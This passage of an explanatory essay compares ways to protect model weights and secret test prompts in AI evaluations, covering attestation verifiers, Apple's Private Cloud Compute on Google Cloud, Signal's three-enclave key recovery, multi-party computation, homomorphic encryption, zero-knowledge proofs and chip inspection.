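A verifier that neither makes the chip nor runs the cloud would be better. Intel is previewing a check of AMD's SEV-SNP machines in Microsoft's Azure, the combination used in the 2024 trial. Intel has no reason to cover for AMD. But the check also relies on a virtual security chip that Microsoft provides as part of the machine's software, so it still requires some trust in Microsoft.

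DigiCert (2026), which issues certificates for websites, announced in June that it would act as a "neutral third-party root of trust" for machines on Google Cloud, after working with Google for a year. DigiCert says it will attest that workloads and environments are authentic and unmodified, but doesn't say what evidence it will examine. If it inspects the chip makers' signatures and keeps its own list of genuine machines, an attacker would have to deceive or compromise DigiCert too. Its involvement would add very little protection if it signs whatever Google tells it about a machine.

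None of these services examines what the measured software does. In the Gemini pilot, an independent verifier would have confirmed the hash of an operating system that outsiders couldn't rebuild.

### Apple's software on Google's machines

The most ambitious attempt so far to divide these roles comes from outside AI evaluation. Apple's Private Cloud Compute processes requests that are too demanding for iPhones and other Apple devices to handle themselves. Until 2026 it ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, which Apple published on 8 June 2026, describes its extension to Google Cloud. Apple is now in much the same position as an evaluator, with secrets to process on another company's machines.

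The table shows what each company contributes and what it can check. It draws on Apple's account and on Google's, which is given in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026).

| Company | What it contributes | What it vouches for |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | The processor, with TDX | The software that the enclave loaded |
| NVIDIA | The Blackwell GPU | The GPU and its firmware |
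| Google | The machines, the data centre and the Titan security chip | The machine's hardware and the software it starts before any enclave |
| Apple | The software that handles requests | Which software Apple devices may trust, and which of Google's machines belong to the system |

Apple and Google wrote the host software together and made it open source. Apple says it will publish all the binaries, as it does for its own data centres, and let researchers examine live machines in a research mode.

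Two of Apple's measures go beyond an ordinary enclave. First, Apple includes the host's firmware and operating system in the trusted computing base and applies the same rules to them, including publication and a ban on privileged access, so it doesn't rely on the enclave alone to keep the host out. Many attacks on SEV-SNP and TDX start with a malicious hypervisor. If the hypervisor must be one Apple approved, an operator has to get past the check on the host before mounting those attacks.

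For any component that could leak users' data if compromised, Apple requires attestation to rest on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in Private Cloud Compute, so a thief cannot use a key from a second-hand server. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) concludes that compromising Intel, NVIDIA or Google alone is not enough to break the chain of verification.

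Apple's own text doesn't name the two vendors for each component. For the software on the processor, the most likely pair is Intel and Google, since Google's Titan chip is the only other root of trust that Apple mentions on that side of the machine. If so, an outsider with a stolen Intel key couldn't produce Titan's signature, and neither could Intel acting alone. Google, however, already controls one of the two required signatures and would need only a stolen Intel key or Intel's cooperation for the other. The arrangement would then depend on the assumption that the cloud operator and the chip maker don't collude, with the same exception for an operator that finds a flaw in the chip.

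A second signature also does not stop an interposer from reading the memory of a genuine machine running approved software. Apple describes no measure against a Google employee who attaches an interposer to a listed machine, although it may have one. Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections over the summer of 2026, and it promised a more detailed technical account later in the year.

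InfoQ quotes Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect, who asks what happens if a government makes a demand of Google that Apple would have fought in court. Adding companies doesn't help much against such a demand, because all four have their headquarters in the United States.

An evaluator could copy most of this design, but one of Apple's requirements doesn't carry over. Apple requires that nobody can attack a chosen user without attacking many others, and it can hide each request among a very large number of others. A double-blind evaluation has one evaluator, on a known machine, at an agreed time, so it can't be hidden this way. The evaluator and the developer would also have to share Apple's role. Each would have to approve the software, and the enclave's secrets would go only to software that both had approved.

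### Signal's three enclaves

Apple's system still computes on one make of processor at a time. The messaging service Signal went further with SVR3, a design that spreads a secret over three makes. *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* (Connell, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes it. A Signal user who loses their phone also loses the key to their messages. SVR3 lets the user recover the key with a short PIN, without letting Signal or anyone else read it.

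Splitting a secret is easy. Take a secret $s$ and two random numbers of the same length, $r_1$ and $r_2$, and give the three enclaves

$$r_1, \qquad r_2, \qquad s \oplus r_1 \oplus r_2.$$

Combining all three gives $s$, while any two of them look like random noise. SVR3 uses a more elaborate scheme because its users remember only a PIN, and an attacker could try every four-digit PIN in a moment. Each enclave therefore answers only a fixed number of guesses, $u$, and then deletes its piece. With $n$ enclaves, of which a guess needs $t+1$, an attacker who has broken into no more than $t$ of them gets at most

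$$\left\lfloor \frac{n\,u}{t+1} \right\rfloor$$

guesses. Signal chose $n = 3$ and $t = 2$, so a guess needs all three enclaves and the attacker gets $u$ guesses.

One enclave runs on Intel's SGX in Microsoft's cloud, one on AMD's SEV-SNP in Google's, and one on Nitro in Amazon's. An attacker has to break all three, so even if every cloud operator can defeat its own enclave, the smallest group that could do so is Microsoft, Google and Amazon together. Connell and colleagues considered dividing the secret among independent organisations instead, but thought that reliable ones were hard to find and expensive.

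SVR3 costs a quarter of a cent per user per year, and a recovery takes 365 milliseconds. When the paper appeared in 2024, Signal had rolled out part of the system to millions of users. The extra security makes recovery less reliable, because all three clouds must be running. Signal can tolerate this because phones keep a copy of the secret and can make a new backup. Users still have to trust Signal's app, since the PIN passes through it.

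### When the makers fail together

Connell and colleagues assume that an attacker is unlikely to find usable flaws in all three types of enclave before somebody patches the first. How much protection this gives depends on whether the failures are independent. Suppose that each maker has a 2 per cent chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is

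$$0.02^3 = 0.000008,$$

or 0.0008 per cent. Now suppose that some shared cause, with a probability of 0.5 per cent, would break all three at once. If $c$ is the probability of the shared cause and $q$ the chance that a maker fails for reasons of its own, the total is

$$c + (1-c)\,q^3.$$

If each maker's overall risk stays at 2 per cent, $q$ is about 1.5 per cent and the total risk is about 0.5 per cent. That is more than 600 times the first figure and still a quarter of the risk of relying on a single maker. A fourth maker would hardly reduce it, because almost all the remaining risk comes from $c$. These percentages are invented, since nobody knows the real ones.

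The memory attacks of 2025 show that different types of enclave can fail from a shared cause. Slashdot's *Intel and AMD Trusted Enclaves, a Foundation For Network Security* reports that Battering RAM and WireTap both exploited deterministic encryption, a weakness that no patch can repair. The attacks broke SGX and SEV-SNP, two of the three enclave types that Signal's SVR3 relies on. Signal's design would probably still have survived, because the attacker would have needed interposers in both Microsoft's and Google's data centres and some other way into Amazon's. Other possible shared causes are a common employer, investor or government, and a mistake in Signal's own software, which runs in all three enclaves.

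### Why a model is harder to split than a key

SVR3 works because nobody uses the secret while it is in storage. The pieces come together only on the user's own phone. A language model has to combine its weights with the prompt to produce anything at all, and most of that work consists of multiplying a table of weights $W$ by a list of numbers $x$ that represents the text. Suppose that two enclaves hold random-looking pieces of each, so that $W = W_1 + W_2$ and $x = x_1 + x_2$. Then

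$$Wx = W_1x_1 + W_1x_2 + W_2x_1 + W_2x_2.$$

The first enclave can compute $W_1x_1$ and the second $W_2x_2$. The two middle terms, $W_1x_2$ and $W_2x_1$, each need a piece from both enclaves, and if the enclaves exchange pieces, both end up with all of them. Cryptographic methods can compute the middle terms without this exchange, but they have high overhead.

An evaluation can still apply Signal's idea to its keys. The developer could split the key to the encrypted weights among three verifiers, each of which would release its piece only after independently checking the enclave. A single corrupt verifier could then no longer give a fake enclave access to the weights. However, once a genuine enclave had reassembled the key, security would depend entirely on that one machine.

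Evaluators could also run the whole test twice, on an Intel machine in one cloud and an AMD machine in another, and compare the scores. Someone who wanted to fake the result would have to corrupt both machines. But both would hold the weights and the prompts, so a thief could choose the easier one. If each machine has an independent 2 per cent chance of being compromised, the second run lowers the chance that someone could fake the result from 2 per cent to 0.04 per cent, but raises the chance that someone could steal the weights or prompts from 2 per cent to almost 4 per cent.

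The evaluator can reduce its own share of that risk by repeating only a random sample of the prompts. If the first machine had falsified a tenth of its answers, checking 50 would catch at least one false answer with probability $1 - 0.9^{50}$, or about 99.5 per cent. This works only if honest machines give the same answers, and different chips round numbers differently, so the evaluator would have to allow for small discrepancies. The weights would still be on both machines. Both would probably also contain an NVIDIA GPU, so they would not be fully independent even though their processors differ. Comparing their answers also would not detect that a developer had supplied a better-behaved model, because both machines would run it.

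### Replacing the enclave with cryptography

Multi-party computation is a family of methods in which the developer and the evaluator each run part of the calculation on their own computer and exchange messages that look random. At the end they learn the agreed result and nothing else. Neither has to rely on a chip maker's signature or a third party's cloud to keep its data secret.

Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024) applied this to private benchmarks in *TRUCE*. TRUCE is an open-source platform from Microsoft Research India that supports several arrangements, including a trusted third party, an enclave, and a multi-party system called EzPC. The researchers timed all three on H100 GPUs, using the seven-billion-parameter model Llama2-7B and a test in which the model supplies the last word of 5,153 passages. The whole-test times below are the time per question multiplied by the number of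 questions.

| Method | Time per question | Whole test | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted third party, no protection | 0.053 seconds | Under 5 minutes | 26 GB |
| Enclave with a confidential GPU | 0.054 seconds | Under 5 minutes | 26 GB |
| Multi-party computation | 12.3 seconds | About 17.6 hours | About 199,000 GB |

The enclave added about 1 per cent to the running time, while multi-party computation made it about 230 times as long. Rajore and colleagues call this tractable, which seems fair for a test with one-word answers. But the Gemini pilot needed full answers, and a model has to repeat the calculation for every token it writes.

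The test conditions were also favorable. The two computers exchanged about 39 GB for each question over a 24-gigabit-per-second link. Over an ordinary one-gigabit connection, sending the messages alone would take about five minutes per question and 18 days for the whole test. Both computers were also virtual machines in Microsoft's cloud, which would defeat the purpose in a real evaluation because an operator that could read both machines could put the pieces back together.

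Multi-party computation still requires some trust. The efficient versions assume that both parties follow the protocol, even if they try to learn what they can from the messages. Other versions do not make this assumption. All parties must know the model's architecture, which the developer of a commercial model may consider as secret as its weights. Sigma, the version of EzPC in these tests, also uses random numbers prepared in advance, and whoever prepares them must not collude with either party.

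These figures date from 2024, and Llama2-7B was a small model even then. The methods have been getting more efficient, but the models that evaluators most want to test are far larger.

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on encrypted data without decrypting it. For a model $f$ and a prompt $x$,

$$\text{Dec}\big(\text{Eval}(f, \text{Enc}(x))\big) = f(x).$$

This suits a double-blind evaluation rather well. The evaluator encrypts its prompts and sends them to the developer, who runs the model on them without being able to read them, and the evaluator decrypts the answers. The weights never leave the developer's building, but the evaluator has no assurance that the developer ran the right model. Computing time is again the main obstacle. In 2025 Jiawen Zhang and colleagues reported that their system NEXUS took 37.3 seconds on GPUs to process one input with BERT-base. That model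 processes text but doesn't generate it, and it has 110 million parameters, less than a sixtieth as many as Llama2-7B.

Zero-knowledge proofs supply the missing assurance that an answer came from a particular model. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short number that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. With each answer, it sends a proof that the committed weights produced that answer. The evaluator can check the proof quickly and learns nothing about the weights. Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported in 2024 that their system zkLLM could prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. The developer has to see the prompt to make the proof, so this method protects the result and the weights but doesn't keep the test secret. The evaluator also needs some reason to believe that customers get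 the committed model.

An evaluator could also ask for a proof that a calculation on encrypted prompts was done correctly. Neither the chip maker nor the cloud operator could then read the secrets, but this would be slower than using encryption or a proof alone. Of these options, only an enclave is still practical for a frontier model that writes full answers.

### Open designs and finished chips

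Publishing chip designs could give outsiders a better view of what is in the hardware that runs evaluations. Two open-source projects publish designs for the part of a chip that holds its keys and checks its firmware. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA launched Caliptra in 2022 as a block that makers can build into a larger processor. OpenTitan, which Google started with partners in 2019, is a design for a whole security chip. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* says that Google uses both, with OpenTitan in its Titan chips.

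A block like Caliptra, which hashes the firmware as the chip starts, could supply the firmware hash that AMD's attestation reports lack. The rest of the processor, including its microcode, would remain closed. The chip maker would still certify the keys, and an open root-of-trust design does not stop someone from tapping the memory.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, proposes a more thorough design called flexHEG. It puts the AI chip and all its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, open-source processor that sits between the chip and the outside world. If anyone tries to open the enclosure, a mechanism wipes the secret keys. An operator would therefore have nowhere to fit an interposer. The AI chip's design could stay proprietary, because anything the chip sent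 out would have to pass through the open-source processor. A signal hidden in the timing of the chip's answers might still get through.

The proposal is meant for agreements between rival states, and its listed uses include evaluations that protect both sides' secrets. Either the chip's owner alone or a quorum of states could set the rules for what the chip may do. All parties would have to be satisfied with how the supply chain for the enclosures and the open processors is secured and monitored. Nobody has built such a device to this standard. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early ones to compromise on security.

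An open design also doesn't show whether the factory followed it. The most reliable way to find out is to grind a chip down layer by layer, photograph each layer with an electron microscope and compare the pictures with the design. In 2023, Endres Puschner and colleagues used this method on four chips and found 37 of the 40 places where the silicon differed from the design files. The three they missed were all on the chip with the smallest features, 28 nanometres, and an H100's features are much smaller. Some changes are also nearly invisible. Georg Becker and colleagues showed in 2013 that a factory could weaken a random number generator by altering the chemistry of its transistors, without changing their shape or wiring.

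Grinding down a chip to inspect it destroys it, so inspectors can't check the one that will run the test. They have to take a sample and hope the rest are the same. Sampling can catch a back door built into every chip, because any one sample could reveal it. But if a chip maker had altered one chip in a thousand and sent it to one operator, inspectors who destroyed 50 of the thousand would have a 5 per cent chance of picking the altered one. Even a perfect photograph of a chip can't show whether its maker kept a copy of the chip's key.
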